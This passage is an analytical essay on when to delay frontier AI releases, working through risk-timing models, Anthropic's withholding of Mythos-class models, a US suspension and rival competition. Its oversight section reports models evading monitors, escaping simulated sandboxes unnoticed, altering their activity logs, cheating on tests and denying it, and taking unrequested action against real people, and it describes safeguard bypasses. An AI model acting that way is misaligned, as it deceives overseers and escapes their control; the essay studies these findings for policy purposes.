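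The answer depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer, which economists measure with a parameter, γ. The highest acceptable risk is 35% when γ is about 1, 4.9% when it is 2, and 1.9% when it is 3. When γ is 2, even infinite wealth raises this limit only to 7.1%, because money can make people only so much better off.

If AI also halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, the limit at a γ of 2 rises from 4.9% to 29%. Extra years of life do not lose their value in the same way in Jones's model, and they directly offset the risk of death. A developer that wants to justify a dangerous launch by its benefits therefore needs good evidence that AI would extend lives, since forecasts of economic growth are much weaker support.

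Jones compares AI with no AI, so his limits are closer to Bostrom's go/no-go model than to the timing rule. He recognises that it may be best to delay until safety work can't reduce the risk any further, and to apply his limits then. *'The AI Dilemma'*, Houlden's extension of Jones's model, allows for safety progress during a pause. A correction in August 2025 reported that an error in the original code had hidden some cases where a pause was worthwhile.

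### What the critics dispute

Most critics accept the arithmetic and object to what it leaves out. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström complains that Bostrom ignores future people and most of what living people want besides long and pleasant lives. He doubts that an ordinary person would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for the chance to live to 1,000. He also thinks nobody should launch superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and notes that Bostrom does not mention consent.

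Häggström is right that an immediate launch is optimal in some of the results at a 95% risk. In the basic model, this happens only if safeguards do not improve at all. With progress of just 0.1% a year, the optimal delay is 17 years. The objection about consent is harder to answer because it does not depend on the numbers. Even if a launch would lengthen the average life, it would expose people to a risk they had not agreed to take.

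Jan Kulveit made a similar point about the surgery analogy in the comments on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He argued that a surgeon asks what the patient wants, and many people want their children to have good lives and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that it could be part of a more plausible view. He added that a patient who makes the final decision can still benefit from an analysis of the risks.

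Another commenter, Oliver Habryka, argued that the same reasoning would have justified every earlier generation in gambling humanity's future on a small chance of immortality. He also objected that the paper often states its conclusions without repeating the moral assumption behind them. That criticism seems fair, because Bostrom writes in the abstract that high risks are "often worth accepting", though he also warns that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

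One commenter tested how much the moral assumption matters by rerunning the basic model for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. With a 20% starting risk and 10% annual progress, the delay rose from eight months to 11 years, by which time the risk would have fallen to about 6%. People would still expect to live for more than 1,000 years. An immediate launch was no longer the best choice in any of the cases in Bostrom's table. The commenter also found a misprint in the table, which gives 14.3 years instead of 31.4 for a 95% risk and 1% annual progress.

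This is strong evidence that the short delays depend on giving future generations no weight. Life expectancy changes so little around the best date that even modest concern for people not yet born is enough to add a decade to the delay.

### From superintelligence to one product

Bostrom treats the launch as a single event, though he acknowledges that superintelligence might arrive through many small advances and releases. He expects the same considerations to apply in that case. For a single frontier model, the rule's reasoning is more useful than its numbers.

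No single release is likely to raise life expectancy to 1,400 years. If a model raised it from 40 years to 41 and a failure would still kill everyone, the launch threshold at 10% annual progress would fall from 19% to about 0.5%. But most harms a release might cause are far smaller than extinction, and a developer can withdraw a hosted model if something goes wrong.

A developer can still ask Bostrom's basic question, which is whether a little more waiting removes more harm than it costs. In the earlier ALARP example, a model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing £500bn of harm, a delay cost £10bn a year in lost sales, and three months of work cut the risk by four-fifths. If the risk falls at a steady rate, *r* is 6.44. At a disproportion factor of 10, the best delay is

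(1/6.44) × ln(10 × 6.44 × 0.5 / 10) = 0.18 years

or about 2.2 months. The three-month delay passes the ALARP test as a whole, but its last few weeks cost more than they are worth. If the successor is also delayed, so that the developer only defers its sales, waiting costs about £0.34bn a year and the best delay is about eight and a half months.

The example assumes very fast progress. Cutting a risk by four-fifths every three months amounts to cutting it by 99.8% a year, which is faster than any rate in Bostrom's tables. If the risk fell by 50% a year, a developer that lost sales by waiting would have no reason to delay under this rule.

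The delays companies announced in 2026 were short by Bostrom's standards. The shortest nonzero delay in his basic table is 1.7 months, for a 1% risk and 99% annual progress. OpenAI's first pause lasted two weeks, and Anthropic planned to delay training by six weeks. But neither company was about to launch the kind of system Bostrom describes, so these delays were not necessarily too short.

A smooth curve may also describe a single product poorly. A developer often knows which flaw it needs to fix or which classifier to finish, and the risk may hardly change until that work is done. Ending the delay halfway through the work would then bring most of the losses from a delay and few of the benefits. The developer would do better to wait until the work is finished, or not to wait at all if the work would take too long.

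## Do safeguards improve enough while a model waits?

The timing rule and the ALARP examples both depend on how fast safeguards improve, but use assumed rates. Evidence on real rates comes mainly from Anthropic, which withheld one class of model from the public twice in 2026. The first wait lasted nine weeks, while the company built new safeguards. The second lasted 19 days and followed an order from the US government.

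### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

On 7 April, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for using the model to find and fix security flaws. The programme started with 11 outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic had already used the model to find thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, one of them 27 years old. An attacker also has to turn a flaw into a working attack, and the model had improved even more at that. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access*, Claude Opus 4.6 turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

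Anthropic never planned to release Mythos Preview, only later models of the same class. It first needed safeguards that could detect and block those models' most dangerous outputs, and it intended to refine them on a less dangerous Opus model. In the system card, a technical report on Mythos Preview's abilities and risks, Anthropic said its findings would also inform the safeguards on later models. The nine weeks therefore measure how long Anthropic took to get models with this level of capability ready for release, not how much safer one fixed model became.

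Some people doubted that safety was the only reason for the wait. InfoQ quotes a Reddit user who suspected that the model was extremely expensive to run and perhaps not very good at other things. The price of Mythos-class models fell by 60% between April and June, which fits that suspicion but doesn't show that cost was the reason for the wait. The software developer Simon Willison found the security risks credible and, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, called the extra time for trusted teams a reasonable trade-off.

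The end of the wait is harder to explain than the beginning. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet developed the safeguards it needed. On 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5 and described the model's safeguards as robust enough for general use. The statements are compatible if the first was about offering Mythos-level hacking skills to everyone. Fable 5 does not do that, because it passes cybersecurity requests to a weaker model. But outsiders reading the first statement would hardly have expected a release a week later. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) notes that the company had confidentially filed for a stock market listing just over a week before the launch. Dianne Penn, a product head at Anthropic, told Nolan that the timing was due to greater confidence in the guardrails.

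### What nine weeks of work produced

In the month before the launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). If doubling the team doubled its output, a team of that size starting on 7 April would have finished in about 47 days instead of 63. Adding people to a technical project rarely helps that much, but the length of a delay does depend on how hard the developer works during it. A company that waits without moving anyone onto safeguards has less reason to expect progress.

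That work mainly produced the classifiers that sent fewer than 5% of Fable 5's sessions to Opus 4.8. Anthropic paid outsiders to test them for a universal bypass, a technique that unlocks a range of harmful behaviour, and the testers found none in more than 1,000 hours. Another outside group sent single harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known bypass techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. However, Anthropic also reported that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, made progress towards a universal bypass in a brief initial session.

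A thousand hours without a bypass is weaker evidence than it may seem. If testers found universal bypasses at a constant average rate of three per 1,000 hours, the chance of finding none in 1,000 hours would be e<sup>−3</sup>, or about 5%. The result is strong evidence against a higher rate, but it is still compatible with one bypass every 330 hours or so. Attackers could spend far more time than that on a popular model, and some may be more skilled than the people who enter bug bounties. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent every universal bypass. It aims to make finding one take enough time and resources that it can catch attackers before they use one at scale.

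Some of the gain in safety came from blocking more requests, which a developer can do without waiting. Anthropic sets its classifiers to catch some requests that are probably harmless, and it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In biology, it had previously blocked a narrow set of weapons-related requests. For Fable 5, it widened the filter to most biology and chemistry requests, and said that it had accepted overly broad safeguards to release the model sooner.

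That was a sensible way to shorten the delay, but it makes progress on the safeguards hard to judge. A filter can catch more harmful requests because it has become better at telling them apart from harmless ones, or because it blocks more of everything. Better discrimination would improve safety without blocking more harmless requests. Anthropic found Fable 5 harder to bypass than its earlier public models, but it did not publish a comparison of its April and June classifiers on the same model. We therefore can't tell from the public evidence whether the risk of misuse fell by half or by nine-tenths over those nine weeks.

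### The head start for defenders

A delay can also make a model less dangerous, even if its own safeguards don't improve, because defenders can use the time to fix flaws that a misused model could otherwise exploit. By 2 June, Glasswing's first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries.

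Flaws still have to be fixed after they are found, however, and Anthropic reported that the bottleneck was now confirming them, telling the people responsible and getting the repairs installed. InfoQ quotes a commenter who pointed out that hundreds of millions of embedded devices, small computers built into other equipment, can't easily be updated and will run flawed software more or less forever. A longer delay would help with the backlog of repairs but do little for those devices.

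This benefit is also temporary. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of the same class within six to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse.

### The suspension of June 2026

Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using it or Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners in the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. It did not require a general shutdown, according to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone on 12 June. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented, and *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, from the law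 firm Greenberg Traurig, described it as an escalation in the use of export controls.

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. By this account, the technique gave access only to routine defensive work that the classifiers had been blocking as a precaution.

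The government has said much less in public. Anthropic complained on the day that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, in a statement quoted at length in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026). Cybersecurity News (2026) attributes the concern to Amazon executives and National Security Agency reviewers, who feared that bypasses could give the wrong people access to the technology. S&P Global reports that Commerce Department official Jeffrey Kessler declined at a congressional hearing to confirm or deny a press report about the role of Amazon's chief executive.

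On 26 June, the department let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, wrote that Anthropic had taken steps "to address the risks", according to Expert Insights' *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models*. The company had promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for future models and report malicious activity. DW adds that the department kept the right to reimpose the restrictions.

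According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's own testing centre agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". If so, it's hard to see what the suspension protected the public from. Anyone who wanted the help the Amazon researchers obtained could have got it from a weaker model throughout those 19 days. The government's best defence is probably that it did not know this on 12 June. A technique that unlocks one minor behaviour might also unlock worse ones, and a few days of testing can show whether it does. That would justify a short pause to investigate, as in the option-value examples, but not necessarily one that also took Mythos 5 away from the defenders who were using it to repair critical software.

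Anthropic used the time to train another classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. This figure covers only one technique, so the overall risk of misuse may have fallen by much less. If attackers had 20 equally useful techniques, blocking one 99% of the time would remove about 5% of their opportunities, and an attacker who already knew another would lose nothing. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

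The repair was still impressively fast, and it shows that developers can fix a known weakness in a filter in under three weeks. But Anthropic could have trained the classifier while Fable 5 stayed on sale, just as software companies usually keep selling a product while they fix a reported flaw. The easier a filter is to repair after release, the weaker the case for a long delay beforehand, provided that the harm in the meantime is small. Even a few days would be too long to leave open a bypass that gave real help with a biological weapon.

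Anthropic also began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for the severity of a bypass. They propose rating a bypass by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how much skill it requires and how easily others could discover it. The Amazon technique would presumably have scored low on the first criterion. An agreed scale might have let the government and the company settle in a day or two whether a suspension was necessary.

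### How filters have improved over a longer period

The best independent evidence on the strength of misuse filters comes from AISI, which had studied more than 30 frontier systems by the time it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The time its testers needed to find a universal bypass rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, about a 40-fold increase, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, published in December 2025. Every system AISI tested was still vulnerable, and the level of protection varied between companies.

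A 40-fold increase in effort doesn't mean a 40-fold fall in risk. Several hours of expert work will discourage a curious teenager, but not a criminal gang that expects to make millions. Most of the reduction may come only when a bypass takes so long that the developer notices the attempt and closes the account. Once somebody publishes a universal bypass, other people can use it without repeating the work.

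We also can't compare those several hours directly with the 1,000 hours of Fable 5's bug bounty, because AISI's testers are specialists and the bounty's total includes everyone who took part. Still, together with the June repair, the two results are good evidence that developers can substantially strengthen misuse filters within weeks or months. A developer that delays a model to strengthen its filters can reasonably expect the wait to help.

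### Alignment and oversight

Misuse filters help against dangerous requests but do much less about a model that pursues its task in ways nobody asked for, as in the Hugging Face incident. To reduce that danger, developers try to train models to behave as intended (alignment) and monitor what they do in case the training has failed. Neither alignment nor monitoring has a comparable record of rapid improvement, and some evidence points the other way.

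AISI calls a system monitorable to the extent that people can tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Developers often have one AI model monitor another by reading its actions, the reasoning it writes down as it works, or both. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts for *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), which describes how these methods might deteriorate. AISI then tracked the relevant properties in its tests of unreleased models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

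One of those properties is models' need to reason in writing, which gives a monitor something to read. The researchers used mathematics problems to measure how much a model could solve without writing anything down. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the best model they had tested before. Recent models were also better at leaving specified things out of their written reasoning when told to, but still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

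In another experiment, the researchers told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2, a later model in the Mythos line, succeeded without raising an alarm. The figure was 32% for another recent model, which AISI identified only by a code name, and below 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of its runs, so about 16% of all its runs ended in an unnoticed escape. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off. The monitor caught almost every escape that required the most complicated steps.

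Developers have seen the same trend in their own models. 凤凰网 reports that Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon less monitorable than previous versions, and that OpenAI found a marked decline in monitorability in GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's agents had tried to alter records of their own activity, but their written reasoning showed this, so a monitor could see it. AISI thinks monitoring is still useful, especially against misbehaviour that takes a lot of reasoning or is hard to hide. It sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

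Models may be getting safer even as they become harder to monitor, as Mills (2026) points out in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, but the evidence on their behaviour is mixed. All five frontier models that AISI tested on cybersecurity tasks in July cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Alignment can also get worse between versions. OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra in September because it was less honest than its predecessor.

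Alignment did not clearly improve during Anthropic's nine-week wait either. In the company's automated tests, Mythos 5 misbehaved about as rarely as Opus 4.8. Keeping misbehaviour this rare in a much more capable model is an achievement. But an agent that can break into most computer systems does more damage each time it misbehaves, so the overall risk has probably gone up.

The difference between filters and alignment is partly that progress on filters is easier to measure. A developer can send a classifier thousands of harmful requests, count how many it misses, and know by the end of the day whether a change has helped. It is much harder to measure how often a model would misbehave if nobody were watching. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. When such a model behaves well, researchers can't easily tell whether the training worked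 or the model recognised the test.

### Are capabilities growing faster?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's capability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate, mostly from software tasks, that this horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, though the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

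At that pace, the time horizon of the best models grows about tenfold in a year, and by about half in nine weeks. Safeguards can still catch up during a delay, even if they improve more slowly than the frontier advances, because the model a developer is holding back does not become more capable while it waits.

The race matters when a developer replaces the model it held back with a newer one. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk from an unprotected model is proportional to its time horizon, and therefore rises tenfold from one year's models to the next. The table shows the risk from releasing each model after a year's delay, relative to releasing the original model today.

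| Yearly fall in risk from better safeguards | The original model, a year later | A new frontier model, a year later |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 5 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 1 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.1 |

If safeguards halve the risk in a year, a developer that waits a year can release its original model at half the risk. If it releases a new frontier model instead, the risk is five times the original level despite the wait. Safeguards would have to cut risk by 90% a year just to keep it from rising. No one has shown that risk grows in this way, and it may grow more slowly for some harms and in sudden jumps for others. Still, the example suggests that a delay adds the most safety when the developer then releases the model it held back, or one not much stronger. Anthropic did roughly that in June with Mythos 5, which was comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger, so no large jump in ability cancelled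 out the nine weeks of work on safeguards.

Delaying one model does not stop attackers' tools from improving. Anthropic's tests of Fable 5 included an automated attacker that could retry a task over 400 turns, and outsiders can presumably build something similar from the best model on the market at the time. A filter that was strong enough in June may need more work by December, even if the model behind it hasn't changed.

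Capability growth may be speeding up. METR studied how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the answer as progress at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. Outsiders can't check much of this. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of it was open to several interpretations.

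If AI speeds up capabilities research, it might speed up work on safeguards just as much, and a short delay would then achieve more than it used to. That is plausible for classifiers, where a model can try thousands of variations and check each one automatically. There is less evidence of a speedup in work that needs judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing good tests is a large part of safety research, so for now AI probably helps more with the safeguards that were already improving fastest.

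### Whether safety research needs the real model

If researchers can only make a model safe by studying it, a developer should train the model first and then wait. Bostrom expects a burst of safety progress once a system exists because researchers can then study it, and this is a common argument against delaying training.

Events in 2026 give it some support, because new models kept surprising the people who tested them. Anthropic had not explicitly trained Mythos 5 to predict how a genetic change would affect the shell of a virus, yet Mythos-class models outperformed sophisticated systems built for protein work at this task. Anthropic cited that result to explain why it had widened its biology filters. A researcher with only the earlier models would also have had little reason to expect the jump from six minutes to 40 in unwritten reasoning. Taylor and Goldowsky-Dill's team could report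 it because AISI had pre-release access to the models.

Filters depend less on the real model, because much of the same dangerous material also comes up with weaker models. Anthropic planned to refine its safeguards on an Opus model before applying them to Mythos-class models. The Amazon technique is further evidence, since models that had been on the market for months could also produce the behaviour it unlocked. A developer could therefore do much of the work on misuse filters before training the model they are meant to protect, and use that model mainly to find out which subjects the filters have to cover.

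Researchers most need the real model for work on alignment and oversight, where studying it is also most dangerous. AISI encountered this danger during one of its cybersecurity evaluations, when agents with internet access went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened control of internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designed them. By 1 October it was ready to restart most of its evaluations.

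The argument for access therefore depends on a developer being able to keep the model contained while learning from it. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that capabilities have outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk, and that risks now appear during development.

Delaying release and delaying training therefore suit different safeguards. When the main danger is misuse by the public, delaying release is usually better, since the developer can adjust its filters to what the model can do and let defenders use the model in the meantime. When the developer isn't confident that it can contain the model or protect its weights, it should delay training until it is confident. It can also work on security and containment without the new model, so it loses less by waiting at that stage. Anthropic's decision to postpone its next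 training run makes more sense as a way to prepare security and containment than as an attempt to learn how that model will behave.

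## Does a delay still reduce risk if other developers carry on?

People who want to misuse a frontier model will usually use an equally capable one if it is withheld. A delay can therefore prevent only the harm that the model adds to what people could do without it, which is called its marginal risk. The June suspension of Fable 5, for example, removed little marginal risk because weaker models on sale could give the same help. The marginal risk of a withheld model also shrinks over time as rival developers catch up.

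### How quickly rivals catch up

Lotz quotes Amodei's estimate that the leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reports that Amodei also thinks they are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of China. A pseudonymous critic, CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic's lead to be under a month by the time the company wants to use it. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so the gap with China also roughly indicates when anyone will be able to download a model as capable as today's best.

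Suppose a developer's model would allow one unit of misuse a month if released today with weak filters. In three months the developer could have filters that stop 80% of that misuse. A closed rival matches the model after three months, with filters that stop 50%. An open-weight model matches it after nine months, and users can remove any filters it has. Misusers always pick the least protected model they can get.

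If the developer releases its model now, there are 12 units of misuse in the first year. If it waits three months, there are none during the wait, half a unit a month for the next six months and one unit a month for the last three, for a total of six. The delay therefore prevents six units, compared with 10.2 if there were no rivals.

| Closed rival catches up after | Open-weight model catches up after | Misuse prevented by a three-month delay | Misuse prevented by forgoing the model |
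|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Never | 10.2 | 12 |
| 6 months | 12 months | 8.4 | 9 |
| 3 months | 9 months | 6 | 6 |
| 1 month | 6 months | 3.5 | 3.5 |

In the last two rows, forgoing the model prevents no more misuse than delaying it. Once a rival offers the same abilities with worse filters, misusers will use the rival's model whether or not the developer ever releases its own. For the same reason, a delay of more than three months would prevent no additional misuse.

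Rivals can also change the result of the ALARP test. In the earlier example, a three-month delay had a safety benefit of £4bn and cost £2.49bn. If rivals reduce that benefit in the same proportion as in the third row, it falls to about £2.35bn, which is less than the cost, and the developer can refuse to wait.

The example is too pessimistic in some ways. Not every misuser will switch models, and defenders can use even a short delay to repair software before attackers have an equally capable tool. The example also treats the rivals' behaviour as fixed, although each rival could use the same argument to justify releasing its own model. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this problem, in which the companies might all be better off waiting but any one of them loses by waiting alone. In the last row of the table, every closed developer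 waits three months and adopts the better filters, which prevents 5.4 units instead of 3.5. Almost all the remaining misuse would come from the open-weight model.

### When the danger is the developer's own model

If one developer delays a model, criminals can use a rival's instead. But the rival's model doesn't make the delayed one any less likely to escape its developer's control, and each company with a model that might escape adds to the total risk.

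Suppose three developers each have a model with an independent 1% chance of escaping and causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99³, or 2.97%. If one developer delays until it has cut its own risk to 0.2%, while the other two carry on, the total falls to 2.19%. That drop of 0.78 percentage points is almost as large as the 0.8-point cut in the developer's own risk.

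That stops being true if the rivals are very dangerous. If each of the three models has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, reducing one model's chance to 10% lowers the total only from 87.5% to 77.5%, since the other two would probably cause one anyway. If all three share a flaw that would make them fail in the same circumstances, fixing one model doesn't change the chance of a catastrophe, and the developer would help more by giving its rivals the fix.

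Amodei's September essay gives some reason to expect shared flaws. He wrote that less severe incidents similar to the attack on Hugging Face had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. He worried that in six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

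Delaying release protects mainly against misuse, so it loses its value faster than other kinds of delay as rivals catch up. A company that expects competitors to match its model within weeks has a weak case for holding back release for months, but may still have a good case for postponing a training run it can't yet contain.

Waiting may do harm here too. Amodei expects well-built AI systems to be among the best defences against carelessly built ones. If he is right, a careful company that falls behind makes its own model safer but leaves everyone less protected against other developers' careless ones.

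### Spending a lead on safety

A developer that is ahead can wait until a rival is about to catch up and still not fall behind. The blogger Scott Alexander wants to keep this option, called "Plan C", open. In Vitalik Buterin's description (*Contra Scott on SURA*, 2026), the more careful companies build very powerful AI as far ahead of everyone else as they can, then work on its safety and release it at the last possible moment before less careful companies overtake them.

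The delay ends when a rival catches up, so the length of the company's lead limits how much safety work it can do. At the 10% annual safety progress used in several of Bostrom's examples, a three-month lead would reduce a 20% risk only to about 19.5%. At 50% a year, a three-month lead would remove 16% of the risk, and a one-month lead would remove less than 6%. The plan works well only if safeguards improve much faster than 50% a year.

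AI might speed up work on safeguards enough to make even a short lead valuable. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes an experiment on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. Many agents working in parallel could do that much work in days. But the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. AI would probably help much less with problems whose solutions are hard to score.

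A company also has to gain a lead before it can use one for safety work, and speeding up to gain it may prompt rivals to speed up too. Suppose two companies would each finish a model in month 12. One speeds up and finishes in month nine, intending to use the next three months for safety work. If its rival responds by finishing in month 11, the leader has only two months for that work, and both models come out a month earlier than if neither company had sped up. The leader's weights also exist three months earlier, which gives more time for someone to steal them or for the model to escape.

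Amodei acknowledges that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic can make up for this by setting standards that other companies copy, which he calls a race to the top. He says this works to some extent even for a company that isn't leading. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that if a company can raise standards from second place, it has less reason to race for first. Buterin objects more basically that Plan C is much the same as an openly nationalistic race, because in both cases people who consider themselves the good side accelerate to stay ahead of the bad one.

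CA23 infers from Anthropic's behaviour that its strategy is a version of Plan C. If the company really will have less than a month for a pause, the pause would end before most safety projects had produced a result.

### A pause that ends if nobody follows

A company can also pause in the hope that others will join it. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a leading company announce that it has stopped either its frontier training runs or all capabilities research. It would define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a common definition. It would also move people to alignment and product work. If other companies did not follow, it would resume training.

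Irving was responding to Alexander's criticism of a strategy called SURA, for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". In Irving's version, a company that fails to persuade anyone loses only the time it spent waiting, and makes some progress on alignment in the meantime. His version includes a condition for ending the delay, whereas Häggström would be content for Anthropic to abandon the project altogether.

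Alexander's critics may share his goal. In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Alexander still supports a global pause and that the practical differences between the two sides are smaller than they look.

Companies could instead each promise to pause only if the others do. Irving doubts that this would be easier to arrange, because companies would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals were doing or would do. His own plan has the same problem later, when the company must decide whether enough others have followed. A rival might announce a pause while continuing its research in private, or stop publishing results. After Anthropic made temporary changes to its pace in the summer, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not just ad hoc decisions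 by individual companies.

### Does progress pile up during a pause?

Another objection is that the first training run after a pause would make up the lost progress in one jump, because companies keep buying chips and researchers keep finding better methods during the pause. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* illustrates this with a hypothetical five-year worldwide ban on advances in AI capabilities. Hardware improves throughout the ban, and when it ends, developers can suddenly train much larger models than before.

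How much computing power builds up depends mainly on how long the pause lasts. If the computing power available for the largest training runs grew fourfold each year, a six-week delay would let a developer start with 17% more than it had planned to use. A three-month delay would give it 41% more, and a five-year ban about 1,000 times as much. The objection is serious for a long ban that ends all at once, but hardly matters for delays as short as those of 2026.

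AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* contrasts two simple models of progress after a pause. In one, progress resumes at its old rate, so every later advance is delayed by the length of the pause. In the other, the developer catches up to where it would have been without the pause. The article puts the truth somewhere in between.

METR estimates that models' time horizons double every 3.6 months. If progress resumes at that rate after a three-month pause, the time horizon grows by a factor of 1.8 in the next three months. If the developer makes up all the lost ground in that time, it grows by a factor of 3.2. The dangerous model then arrives on its original date, and people have less time to learn from the weaker models that come before it. Regulators could reduce this danger by lifting a restriction in steps instead of all at once.

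AI Impacts looked for a similar jump in other technologies and found no real examples. Land speed records come close, but the rapid gains didn't last and few people were working on them. This is mildly reassuring, though few technologies have stopped advancing while their main input kept getting cheaper, as computing power probably would during a pause in AI.

Lifland used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to forecast the effect of Anthropic's own delay. He estimated that delaying pre-training by six weeks, while other research continued, would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. By this estimate, the company would make up more than nine-tenths of the lost time. The objection is therefore largely right that such a delay does little to slow AI down, but the jump afterwards would be small because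 only six weeks of progress had accumulated. Anthropic would still have had six more weeks to protect its weights and work on alignment before the run began, which was the purpose of the delay.

Researchers disagree about whether chips or ideas limit progress, and what would accumulate during a longer pause depends on the answer. According to Tom's Hardware, Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought thinks a shortage of computing power might not slow an AI-driven software boom until its late stages. Epoch AI replies that if research needs both computing power and intellectual work, better software alone will stop being enough. If Epoch is right, companies that could keep buying chips during a pause would stockpile what they need most. A pause in large training runs would achieve little under Davidson's view unless it also covered research.

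### The turn to pacing

In 2026, several frontier AI companies began asking for a way to slow development. In a June report, Anthropic warned that AI might eventually design and train its own successors without people, which is called recursive self-improvement. Claude already wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase in May. The company argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow or pause frontier development so that society and alignment research could keep up.

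Anthropic did not offer to pause alone. It wanted well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with a way to verify that they had. According to a summary by Fudan University, the report argued that one laboratory stopping by itself would accomplish much less, because it would fall behind while its competitors advanced. This applies the marginal-risk argument to development itself. The reasoning is sound, but a lone pause would still reduce risk somewhat, particularly the risk that Anthropic's own model escapes.

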